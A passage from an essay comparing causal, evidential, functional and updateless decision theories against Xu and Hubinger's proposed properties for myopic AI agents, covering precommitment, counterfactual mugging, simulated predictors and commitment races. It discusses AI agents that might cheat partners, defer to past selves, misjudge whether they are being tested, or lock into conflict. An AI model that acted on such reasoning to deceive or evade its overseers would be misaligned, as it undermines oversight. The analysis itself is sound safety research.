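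They aren't neutral in sense A. If a sign identified each exit, the UDT driver would continue at the first and leave at the second, and he would get 4 instead of 4/3. He randomises only because he can't tell which exit he is at. Similarly, a UDT agent facing a predictor that may be simulating it doesn't need to assign a probability to being the simulation. But it takes one box because a simulation may exist, and its policy also determines what the simulation does.

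### What replaces the probabilities

ADT agents still have to decide how much the different instances matter, which brings back much of the old disagreement. Beauty pays up to 67p if she adds up the gains of all her awakenings. If she treats her awakenings as separate people and cares about their average gain, she pays only up to 50p, because after tails both of them buy and each gains 1 − x, so the average is also 1 − x.

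Selfishness is ambiguous. Armstrong considers a version with no original Beauty, in which the experimenters create one person after heads and two after tails. If one of these people cares only about her own body, she is indifferent to a heads world in which the other person exists instead of her, and she pays up to 67p. If she cares about whichever psychologically identical person exists after heads, but only about herself after tails, she pays up to 50p.

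Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment shows how much can depend on this. Physics leaves open whether the universe is small or vast. In the simplest version, the small universe contains one such philosopher and the vast one contains a trillion trillion. A philosopher who uses SIA is almost certain that the universe is vast and will bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one. A selfish ADT philosopher of the second type bets at even odds, because he doesn't benefit when his counterparts win. One who adds up everyone's welfare accepts the long odds, because if the universe is vast, a trillion trillion philosophers win the same bet. Armstrong argues that this is no stranger than any other case of weighing a huge benefit against a small probability.

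This seems better than arguing over which probability is correct, because a designer can at least choose what the agent values. But it makes neutrality in sense B less useful for Xu and Hubinger's purposes. Their myopic agent values reward at the current step, and before it has observed anything, there is no current step to favour. A designer who gave it UDT would have to specify how to combine the rewards at different steps, and adding them up would make the agent care about the whole run.

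| Theory | Sense A: does doubt about who it is never change its act? | Sense B: can it decide without a probability of being each instance? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Only if its beliefs leave no doubt | No |
| EDT | Only if its beliefs leave no doubt | No |
| FDT (2017 formula) | No | Yes, once its values say how instances count |
| UDT and ADT | No | Yes, once its values say how instances count |

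### Must it know who it is, or only think so?

The table shows why Xu and Hubinger said only that CDT agents "might" have property 3. CDT specifies how an agent should act given its credences, but not which credences it should have. A CDT agent has the property if something other than CDT has made it certain who it is.

Certainty of this kind can lead to worse results. If the absent-minded driver is always sure that he is at the first exit, he continues at both and gets 1. If he is always sure that he is at the second, he leaves at the first and gets 0. In both cases he does worse than a driver who admits he doesn't know which exit he is at.

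The designers might accept that the agent does worse, but their own test could also fail. When the button's penalty falls on every agent after step 1000, an agent certain that it is at an early step presses, while an agent certain that it is past step 1000 values pressing at −9 and refrains. The second agent does what the list was meant to prevent, yet it satisfies the wording of property 3 because it "always thinks it knows who it is".

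A commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post gave the example of an agent certain that it is in a simulation. The commenter concluded that designers would have to instil the specific belief that the agent is on an original planet, where life appeared naturally, and not on a simulated one or inside some larger interstellar civilisation. The reply was that uncertainty might still be undesirable in some sense. That may be so, but removing the uncertainty helps only if the right belief replaces it. Xu and Hubinger mention planning with only the most likely model of the world as a possible approach, but this would not help an agent that thinks a simulation is most likely.

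The belief would also have to be extremely firm. Against a simulating predictor, a credence of just over 1 in 1,001 in being the simulation is enough to make a CDT agent that cares about the real participant's money take one box. If the opaque box might hold a billion instead of a million, about 1 in a million is enough. For any credence above zero, a large enough prize would make the agent take one box, provided that its utility keeps rising with the money.

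An agent with a credence of exactly zero that it is in a simulation would ignore that possibility at any stakes, but if it updates in the standard way, it can never raise that credence. If its developers did test it in a simulation and it noticed flaws, it would have to attribute them to something else, and it would remain wrongly certain that it was not being simulated.

Against a simulating predictor, designers could instead make the agent care only about its own reward. That doesn't work for the button with the penalty after step 1000, because the penalty would reduce the agent's own reward, so the agent would press only if it believed it was at an early step.

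## Can they bind themselves in advance?

*Open Problems with Myopia* says that a CDT agent is unable to precommit, but also that it would rewrite itself to keep a bargain. These claims seem to conflict because "able to precommit" can mean several things. It can mean that an agent wants something to hold it to a later choice, that it has a device that does so, such as a lock or an enforceable contract, or that it will make the choice when the time comes although nothing forces it to. A CDT agent often wants to be held to a choice, and a device will hold it as firmly as any other agent, but it can't follow through unaided.

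### A lift out of the desert

The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in a desert when a driver offers it a lift to the city if it agrees to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She can't enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once it reaches the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying, so it keeps its money. An EDT agent also keeps its money, because it already knows it is safe and learning that it had paid would only be bad news.

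An agent that can foresee this while still in the desert knows that a promise to pay would be a lie. Suppose the driver leaves behind anyone she believes to be lying. An agent that will pay then expects to lose

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990,

and an agent that promises but won't pay expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. A CDT agent in the desert would therefore give up to $979,010 for a device that forced it to pay the $1,000. Without the device, it will refuse to pay if it ever reaches the city, so the driver will almost certainly leave it behind.

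An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision function returned "pay" on arrival. The driver's judgement depends on that output, because the promise is a lie if the agent won't pay. The agent doesn't condition on having arrived, so it makes the same calculation at the cash machine as it would have made in the desert, and pays. A UDT agent reaches the same answer by comparing policies.

| Where the agent is | Loss if it pays | Loss if it doesn't |
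|---|---|---|
| In the desert, by any of the theories | 10,990 | 990,000 |
| In the city, by CDT or EDT | 1,000 | 0 |
| In the city, by FDT or UDT | 10,990 | 990,000 |

### What can hold a CDT agent to its word?

A CDT agent works out its choice afresh each time. A plan it made yesterday affects today's choice only if making the plan changed what today's acts will cause.

A physical change can do this. If the agent sets up a bank transfer in the desert that it can't cancel, it has no choice left to make in the city. A penalty also works. If a third party holds $5,000 of the agent's money and will return it only if the agent pays the driver, then paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $5,000. Reputation can work the same way. Suppose drivers talk to each other, and the agent sees a 1% chance of being stranded again and needing one of them. Refusing then costs it about 10,000 in expectation,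 so it pays.

Xu and Hubinger's time-limited myopic agent would be harder to bind. Neither a future penalty nor a damaged reputation would deter it from breaking a commitment, so only a physical lock or an immediate penalty would work.

The commitment must also be visible to the other party. The LessWrong post *Pre-commitment* points out that, in Newcomb's problem, a commitment earns the million if the predictor can read it, and is binding if the agent follows through. If the hitchhiker set up a transfer that it couldn't cancel and the driver couldn't detect, it would be bound to pay but wouldn't get a lift.

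A CDT agent wants to bind itself only when doing so could still cause something good. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the philosopher Christopher Meacham considers a Newcomb problem in which the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born. A CDT agent sees no point in binding itself to one-box in this case, even if it has a perfect commitment device, because nothing it does can affect the prediction.

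Meacham also distinguishes two ideas of binding. It could be an extra act that takes the agent straight to the outcome a plan would have produced, or it could be willpower, the ability to make a plan and always carry it out. He points out that willpower wouldn't help an agent that always follows standard decision theory. Such an agent would already carry out any plan that the theory recommends at every step, and it would have to stop following the theory to carry out any other plan.

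In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a bound agent as having turned its future self into an automaton that executes the plan without deciding anything. A CDT agent that bound itself early enough could therefore leave with only the opaque box, although CDT never recommends one-boxing as a choice.

This removes the apparent conflict between Xu and Hubinger's verdicts. A CDT agent can't commit itself just by resolving to do something, but it will use a commitment device when one is available, and rewriting its own decision rule would be such a device. Whether it can precommit therefore depends as much on its circumstances as on its decision theory.

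### A reward for the intention alone

In the hitchhiker's case, the driver wants the money. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a deal in which the other party doesn't care what the agent eventually does. A billionaire has a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and you would have the money hours before it was time to drink.

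*On the Rationalist* (2009) explains Kavka's argument that you can't form the intention to drink, and so can't win the money, even though intending to drink seems easier than drinking. Tomorrow afternoon you will either already have the million or not, and drinking will bring you only a day's illness. If you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink tomorrow, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

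A CDT agent that understands itself is in this position. What an FDT or UDT agent does depends on how the billionaire detects intentions. Suppose a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000. If he predicts whether the agent will drink, a policy of drinking is worth $990,000 and not drinking is worth $0, so the agent drinks. If his test could detect a genuine intention that the agent later drops, the best policy would be to intend at midnight to drink and then pour the toxin away in the afternoon, which is worth the full $1 million.

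It isn't clear that an agent that knows its own policy could do this, because if it knows it will pour the toxin away, it doesn't seem to intend to drink it. Mele complains in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that commentators have mostly asked which intentions are rational, although the puzzle also raises difficult questions about what intending is. In any case, FDT and UDT agents carry out an act that is bad for them in itself only if being an agent that carries it out is what brings the reward, and having planned the act is not enough.

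### Doing without a device

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT agents don't need binding precommitments because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot. This is a practical advantage because precommitting takes foresight and may use up resources. For example, the hitchhiker may not have thought to set up a bank transfer before getting lost.

Meacham had already constructed a similar rule, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able to. A strategy S assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and its value is

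CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w. Here ic(w : S) is the agent's initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows S, and iu(w) is the initial utility of w. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and does what that strategy says about its present situation. Meacham stresses that this requires no willpower and no earlier act of committing.

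The rule "Do what you would have bound yourself to do" is very close to UDT, but the supposition that you had bound yourself can be causal or evidential. If it is causal, the agent still takes both boxes when the prediction came before its birth, since no strategy of its own could have caused the predictor to fill the box. Under this rule the hitchhiker pays, but a causal theorist who follows it doesn't always reach FDT's answers.

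EDT agents can also benefit from a device that binds them. Meacham discusses a case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win that bet. If an EDT agent is told it will win, it bets on the Red Sox to win $2 rather than $1, and if told it will lose, it bets on the Red Sox to lose $1 rather than $2. It therefore always bets on the Red Sox and expects to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. Before hearing any predictions, the EDT agent would want to bind itself to bet on the Yankees too.

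| Theory | Does it want a commitment? | Would a device hold it? | Does it follow through without one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yes, if making the commitment can still cause a benefit | Yes | No |
| EDT | Yes, if it will later learn something that changes its choice for the worse | Yes | Only if following through is still good news at the time |
| FDT and UDT | Rarely, since they would follow through anyway | Yes | Yes, if the other party's choice depends on whether they would |

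### Is it rational to stick to a plan?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves an agent badly, even though each choice seems well suited to the agent's concerns. Philosophers distinguish three ways of approaching such a series. A naive agent starts on the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will later want to finish. A sophisticated agent works backwards, predicting its last choice and treating that prediction as fixed when it makes earlier ones. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it has adopted it. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

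A naive hitchhiker sincerely plans to pay, then changes its mind in the city. It might get a ride from a driver who detects only lies, since it believed what it said, but not from one who predicts what it will do. A sophisticated CDT hitchhiker foresees that it won't pay and looks for a way to commit itself in advance. A resolute hitchhiker pays because it decided to in the desert. UDT also recommends paying, but doesn't rely on an earlier decision, so a UDT agent would pay even if it had been unconscious in the desert and the driver had judged it by scanning its brain.

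Standard decision theory can lead to disaster even when nobody is predicting anything. In a case by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, which Meacham retells, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one at ever shorter intervals, finishing within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. One more piece can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she always does better by accepting it, whatever she does with the others. She therefore accepts them all, for a net loss of 9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

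Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that nothing is wrong with the theory, and that rational agents who can't bind themselves simply do badly in some situations. Meacham objects that even if Eve would be fine with a binding device, that doesn't justify the advice she gets without one. Their defense would work if no decision rule could save an agent without a device, but his cohesive theory allows Eve to stop taking pieces. His objection to their defense seems right, but it doesn't show that Eve should be resolute, because a causal theorist can still ask what she gains by refusing any particular piece.

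Schwarz sides with the causal theorist in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, where he discusses Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case. The visible box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if a highly reliable predictor expected you to one-box. After you choose, but before anyone opens the box, you must bet on whether she was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

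| Plan | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet she was right | 125 | −75 |
| One box, then bet she was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, then bet she was right | 25 | 25 |
| Two boxes, then bet she was wrong | 175 | −25 |

A sophisticated CDT agent knows it will bet that the predictor was right. If it also expects that she predicted one box, it gets 125 by taking one box and 25 by taking both, so it takes one. But taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong would have paid 50 more, whatever she predicted. Ahmed argues that this undermines the case for two-boxing, which rests on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would leave you better off. CDT breaks the same principle when applied to a sequence of acts.

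Schwarz replies that the principle applies only to what an agent can control. At the first stage you can't control how you will bet, and at the second you can't change which boxes you took, so you can't bring about the better sequence at either stage. He suggests treating your future acts like those of another person. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better by both cooperating, but neither could have made that happen alone. So a plan you would choose if you could settle everything at once may differ from one you can rationally carry out step by step.

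Planning ahead can also hurt a CDT agent. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an agent that makes the two decisions separately gets about 125. If it had to make both at once, whichever definite plan it leaned towards would look worse than some other plan. It would remain undecided, with an expected payoff of 75. A UDT agent also chooses a whole plan, but it expects the prediction to match, so it takes one box, bets that the predictor was right and gets about 125.

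Schwarz gives another example, "Middle Knowledge", summarised in his posts on decision theory. The left door has $7 behind it. The right door has a black box and a white box behind it, and a psychologist has put $10 in whichever box she thinks you would take if you went in. You may take only one box. If you have no idea which you would take, a causal comparison of complete plans values "right, then black" and "right, then white" at $5 each, so going left for $7 looks best. But if you consider only which door to take, you can reason that whichever box you chose would probably hold the $10, so you should go right, and resolutely sticking to the plan of going left would cost you $3.

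These cases show that resoluteness helps a CDT agent only if the agent chose a good plan, and CDT may not value plans in a way that picks one out. But they don't show that the hitchhiker should refuse to pay, since CDT itself ranks the plan to pay first in the desert.

Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, give a different argument for coherence over time, comparing a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball is hit. A rational person's intentions fit together across time, they say, and this links the choice in Newcomb's problem to the prediction through a common cause. They conclude that the usual argument for two-boxing is mistaken. The comparison describes people well, but a causal theorist already accepts that the choice and the prediction have a common cause, and still takes both boxes.

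Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we would expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, whereas CDT advises its followers to stop using it in future dilemmas. They report that some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational. Someone who thinks rationality concerns only what an agent can now control has no reason to reject this position, but holding it means admitting that a rational hitchhiker without a precommitment device will probably die in the desert.

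### Pretending to accept

As an example of acausal trade, suppose two agents live too far apart to exchange any signal, but each has a good model of the other. Each can spend 1 on something worth 10 to the other, and will do so only if it predicts that the other will too. If both spend, each gains 9. An FDT or UDT agent spends its 1 if the other agent's prediction depends on its decision and is right more than 55% of the time, the same threshold as in the button game. A CDT agent keeps its 1, because spending it can't cause the other agent to do anything.

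Xu and Hubinger wanted their agent to pretend to accept such a deal, but a CDT agent has no reason to pretend here, because nothing it does to look cooperative can reach the other agent. The same is true of the button game, in which the agent's predecessor has already acted, and a myopic agent doesn't care what its successor will do. (An agent that thinks it may be its partner's simulation is an exception, since its behaviour might then affect the partner after all.)

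Pretending can help only if it causally affects the partner's decision, as it does in the desert. A CDT hitchhiker that openly refuses to pay is certain to lose 1,000,000. If it lies, it has a 1% chance of fooling the driver, so it expects to lose 990,000. It therefore lies if it can't bind itself. If it can, it prefers to do so, because that reduces the expected loss to 10,990. Lying would be better only if the driver's accuracy were below about 50.03%. So a CDT agent doesn't meet the second property's requirement that it "always try to cheat". It cheats only when it can't bind itself or when its partner is barely better than chance at detecting lies.

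Pretending that it will pay doesn't help an agent against a good predictor, because she also predicts that it will back out. To fool her, everything she examines would have to look the same as it would in an agent that really pays. This gets harder the more she examines, and if she could follow the agent's reasoning to the end, only an agent that really pays would convince her.

### Choice or commitment?

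Since almost everyone agrees that the hitchhiker should bind itself if it can, some people suggest that CDT is a theory of which act is rational, while FDT and UDT are theories of what an agent should have committed itself to. On this view, paying in the city is irrational, but a rational agent would have arranged beforehand to do it. This would explain why supporters of the different theories agree about commitments but still disagree about choices.

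The ability to bind oneself in advance would also make FDT easier to accept, because agents could adopt FDT by making one very general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding and doubts that it is always wise. He imagines "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would two-box in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge case, but those disposed to one-box in the original get $1,000 and those disposed to two-box get $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks this case is no more far-fetched than the original, so we can't say in general which disposition pays better.

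With perfect predictors, a one-boxing disposition gains 999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses 1,000,000 in the Revenge case, so it is worth having if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that it is much more likely, because people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so many of those everyday cases may not be Newcomb problems. A UDT agent would compare the two cases using its prior. If it thought the Revenge case more likely, its best policy would be to two-box in Newcomb's problem.

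The commitment view fits the hitchhiker case well, because an earlier commitment would have caused the driver to help. It fits less well when no earlier commitment could have had such an effect, for example when two agents with separate histories happen to run the same decision function. Under FDT they should still cooperate, and Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a claim about which choice is rational, so FDT seems to be more than a theory of commitment. Whether it is wouldn't matter much to Xu and Hubinger, since an agent that has committed to not pressing the button also doesn't press it.

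### Racing to commit

The ability to commit also creates a risk. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose purely by consequences have an incentive to commit as early as possible, before they have thought enough. His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash.

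Let the winner get 1 and the loser −1, with 0 each if both swerve and −10 each if they crash. Suppose a driver thinks her opponent will throw out his wheel at the same moment with probability b. Throwing out hers is worth (1 − b) − 10b = 1 − 11b. If she keeps it, she swerves when she sees that he has committed, and otherwise both swerve, so keeping it is worth −b. She should therefore throw it out whenever b is below 10%, but if both drivers reason this way, they crash.

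Kokotajlo says that committing "first" here means committing before learning about the other agent's commitments, regardless of clock time. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so the incentive to commit early is also an incentive to become updateless early. Bluffing doesn't help an agent if others can observe its thoughts. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into war.

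A UDT agent can try to avoid this with a policy that depends on what it learns, such as swerving if the other driver has no steering wheel. But if the other driver predicts that policy, he will throw out his wheel to make the agent swerve. A policy of never swerving prevents this exploitation but causes a crash when the other driver has the same policy. Under UDT, the agent chooses between the two policies using its prior, which may contain very little information about the agents it will meet.

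*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes how powerful AI systems might make credible commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. One system could then offer to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other system had committed to the same strategy. But according to the agenda, the same ability would let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

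A CDT agent with no commitment device can't take part in such a race. It can't credibly threaten to do anything it would later regret, so it won't start a war of this kind. But it will give in whenever another agent's commitment makes giving in the better option, and a rival that knows this can demand a great deal. A device would protect it from such demands, but would also let it join the race.

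## Do they pay when they already know they will not benefit?

Unlike a hitchhiker who pays the driver in the city after getting the lift, the agent in a counterfactual mugging is asked to pay after receiving nothing. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an honest predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid her $100 after tails. If it lands tails, she asks for the $100. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed tails.

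Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so it has no reputation to protect. It didn't know about the game in time to sign a contract that would fine it for refusing. He also stipulates that the coin was deterministic, so the agent can't justify paying by pointing to a quantum branch in which it won.

### Before and after the toss

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

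0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. After tails, paying costs 100 and refusing costs nothing.

The theories differ in whether the agent updates on the result of the coin flip. A CDT agent updates on tails, and nothing it does now can cause a payment that depended on heads. An EDT agent also updates. Paying would be excellent evidence that it would have received $10,000 after heads, but it now gives heads a probability of zero, so this evidence doesn't raise its expected payoff. A UDT agent doesn't update, so it compares policies using the original 50–50 odds.

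| | Probability of heads used | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0 | −100 | 0 | Refuses |
| EDT | 0 | −100 | 0 | Refuses |
| UDT | 0.5 | 4,950 | 0 | Pays |

The predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. If she predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability r, the policy of paying has a higher expected payoff than the policy of refusing by 10,000r − 5,050, so a UDT agent pays when r is above 50.5%.

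LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same three verdicts. It adds that CDT seems to recommend paying if the predictor keeps coming back and paying now improves the agent's chance of getting the $10,000 next time. Nesov's version happens only once, so the agent has no such causal reason to pay.

Xu and Hubinger say that CDT has property 4, never accepting counterfactual muggings, which is correct for Nesov's version. But the exception that applied to Newcomb's problem also applies here. If the predictor responds to heads by simulating the agent and telling it that the coin landed tails, an agent that hears "tails" is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it cares about the real agent's money, paying is equally likely to gain 10,000 or lose 100. Paying therefore has an expected value of 4,950 under CDT, as it does under UDT, and CDT recommends paying whenever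 the agent's credence in being the simulation is above 1/101.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with two buttons. STOP gives it +1 and ends the environment, while DEFERENCE gives it −1 and the previous episode's agent +10. An agent that finds itself existing could take the +1, but part of the reason to defer is that it may be a simulation its past self is running to decide whether to let it exist. If so, deferring improves its chances of existing. Xu and Hubinger add that a past self could probably work out what its successor would press without simulating it. They worry that a deployed system might defer to earlier versions of itself for this reason, especially if a little deference reduces its reward only slightly.

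The payoffs make the test harder to interpret, though. An agent that expects its own successor to defer gets −1 + 10 = 9 by deferring and 1 by stopping. Even a CDT agent that is certain it is real will therefore defer if it counts that 10 as its own reward.

### A mugging without a mugger

Property 4 also mentions the Counterfactual Mugging Poker Game, which Scott Garrabrant devised. Player A draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it. Player B, who is in another room but reasons very well about A, then states a probability p that the card is high. A loses p² dollars whatever the card is. B loses p² if it is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If B's real credence in "high" is q, his expected loss is

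(1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)²,

which is smallest at p = q, so he states what he believes. They play once, and A has drawn a low card.

If A shows her card, B says 0 and she loses nothing, the best possible result. If she hides it, she loses p², where p is the number B states. A CDT agent shows the card because B has already formed his view of what she tends to do, and hiding the card can't change that view. An EDT agent that has seen its card also shows it.

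A's policy of showing low cards hurts her when the card is high. B knows she would have shown a low card, so when she shows nothing, he says 1.

| A's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards, hide high ones | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Never show a card | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A also loses 0.5 on average if she always shows her card or shows only high ones. A UDT agent therefore hides its low card and accepts a loss of 25 cents that it could have avoided. Showing low cards only some of the time doesn't help either. If A shows a fraction s of her low cards, her average loss is 1 ÷ (2(2 − s)), which rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as s goes from 0 to 1.

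The dilemma in the mugging doesn't depend on an eccentric predictor, because it also arises in this game, where nobody offers A a deal. A faces it because she would like to keep some cards secret. An official who will "neither confirm nor deny" even harmless reports faces the same dilemma. The game also suggests why a designer might want property 4, though Xu and Hubinger don't give this reason. If an agent always reveals its low cards, its silence shows that it holds a high one, and people overseeing an AI system would presumably like to be able to learn from its silence.

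### When the agent can see the million

In both cases so far, the agent's choice is correlated with something elsewhere, and the agent also knows which branch it is in. A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, makes it possible to separate these two features. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave behind the $1,000 in box A. In this case, the agent sees that both boxes are full.

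A CDT agent takes both boxes, as it would if box B were opaque. An EDT agent would leave the $1,000 if box B were opaque, but once it can see the million, its choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains. It compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. A good predictor foresees this, so EDT agents nearly always find box B empty.

An FDT agent asks what would happen if its function returned each option on the input "both boxes full". With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the sums are

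one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

The 1,000 in each line comes from cases where box B is empty and the agent takes box A. FDT and UDT agents both leave the $1,000 behind even though they can see that the million is there.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the EDT agent's position is absurd because it would pay for a blindfold. If it put one on before the prediction and the predictor knew, it would face the ordinary Newcomb problem and expect 990,000 instead of 11,000. They think a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. They also observe that the transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, yet many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes. They attribute this to how each story is told and to the moral overtones of betraying a rescuer. But if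 gratitude explains why people would pay the driver, their willingness to pay is weak evidence for FDT.

The step that makes an FDT agent one-box here also makes it pay the mugger. Under the 2017 formula, it intervenes on its output for the input "tails, and she is asking", leaves the coin at 50–50, and values paying at 4,950. The version of FDT that chooses whole policies also pays. But one could build a theory in which the agent first updates on what it has seen and then intervenes on its decision function. That agent would be certain of tails and would refuse. People often read timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor, this way, though according to the LessWrong Wiki its answer to the mugging seems undefined. Some of FDT's supporters consider updatelessness optional. So Xu and Hubinger's claim that FDT agents accept counterfactual muggings is true of the published formula but perhaps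 not of every theory called FDT.

(The expression that Yudkowsky and Soares print for the transparent boxes does include the condition that the agent sees a full box. If that meant updating, their agent would take both boxes. Their sum counts cases in which box B is empty, so it can't mean that.)

### Choosing the worse option knowingly

The objection to paying is that the agent knows what each option will bring and takes the one that brings less. This violates what MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, calls "Guaranteed Payoffs", the principle that an agent that is certain of the payoffs of its options should choose the option with the highest payoff.

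His most striking example is a choice between two boxes, which *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* retells. The agent can see a live bomb in the left box, which will kill it if it takes that box. The right box is safe but costs $100. A predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from its choice. Under FDT, the agent should take the left box.

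An agent whose policy is to go left even when it sees a bomb will almost never see one and saves $100, while an agent whose policy is to go right pays $100 nearly every time. Going left is therefore the better policy unless death is worse than losing $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶, although the agent in the story has already seen the bomb.

Schwarz grants that such agents may fare better on average, and he regards it as standard lore that irrationality is sometimes beneficial. In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If he exposes her as a blackmailer, they both suffer, so once she has threatened him, he is better off paying. She knows this and blackmails him. If Donald were known to be irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Schwarz thinks this disposition would be useful to Donald but still irrational.

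A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* gave the usual updateless argument for paying. If the predictor told you that she would have given you $10,000, but that she had simulated you and you refused to pay, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Being that sort of person means paying when she asks. Another commenter objected that the coin has already landed, so the agent no longer faces even odds. Neither addressed the other's point, since the first was judging the disposition to pay and the second the act of paying.

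A symmetrical version avoids the objection that payers lose out in the branch they are in. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid after the other result. Agents that pay always leave with $9,900, and agents that refuse always leave with $0. However, an EDT agent would pay too, provided it takes its choice after heads as evidence of what it would have done after tails. The case is therefore a much bigger problem for CDT than for updating.

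Everyday analogies are less helpful than they seem. In one from the comments, two tickets remain in a lottery, and one of them is certain to win $10,000. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Most people who replied thought you owed him the $100. But you will still live next to Bob, which is a separate reason to repay him, and nothing in the story suggests that he would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to.

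Other commenters raised the stakes. In one version, the predictor would have explained how to build a friendly AI if the coin had landed the other way. It didn't, and she asks you to murder 15 people. One commenter said they would do it. When the stakes rose further, another replied that you were more likely to have gone insane than to have met such a predictor. That is sensible advice for a person, but it doesn't change what an updateless agent would do if it trusted the predictor. The agent would do real harm for a benefit it knew would never arrive, which is a good reason for a designer to want property 4, whatever philosophers decide.

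### Which prior?

A UDT agent judges policies by its prior, so whether it pays can depend on that prior. In Nesov's case, it pays if its prior probability of heads is above 1/101. The probability of meeting such a predictor, however small, doesn't affect the decision, because it scales the expected gain after heads and the expected loss after tails by the same factor.

What does matter is who else the agent might have met. A commenter invented "No-mega", a predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *not* have paid the mugger. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and the original predictor otherwise. A policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below 99/299, or about 33%. (The commenter who first worked this out got 9/29, about 31%, by in effect entering the $100 as $1,000.)

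Defenders of paying answered that the agent has actually met the original predictor, while No-mega is imaginary. Strictly, a UDT agent can't use that answer, because it is not supposed to update on which predictor it meets. It has to argue instead that its prior gave No-mega much less weight, or that another predictor who rewards payers cancels No-mega out. Either may well be true. But then the agent pays because of its opinions about predictors it has never met, so the case for paying is weaker than it looks from the figure of 4,950 alone.

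It is also unclear where the prior should come from. Nesov's agent never had a time when it knew the rules but not how the coin had landed, so "what you would have committed to beforehand" can't refer to a state of mind it actually had. Someone has to construct that state of knowledge by removing one fact and keeping others. If the agent instead uses beliefs it really held, they may date from a time when it was ignorant or badly mistaken, and a UDT agent never stops deferring to its prior. If it goes back only as far as this morning, it avoids most of those mistakes but loses the benefit of any commitment it would have needed to make earlier.

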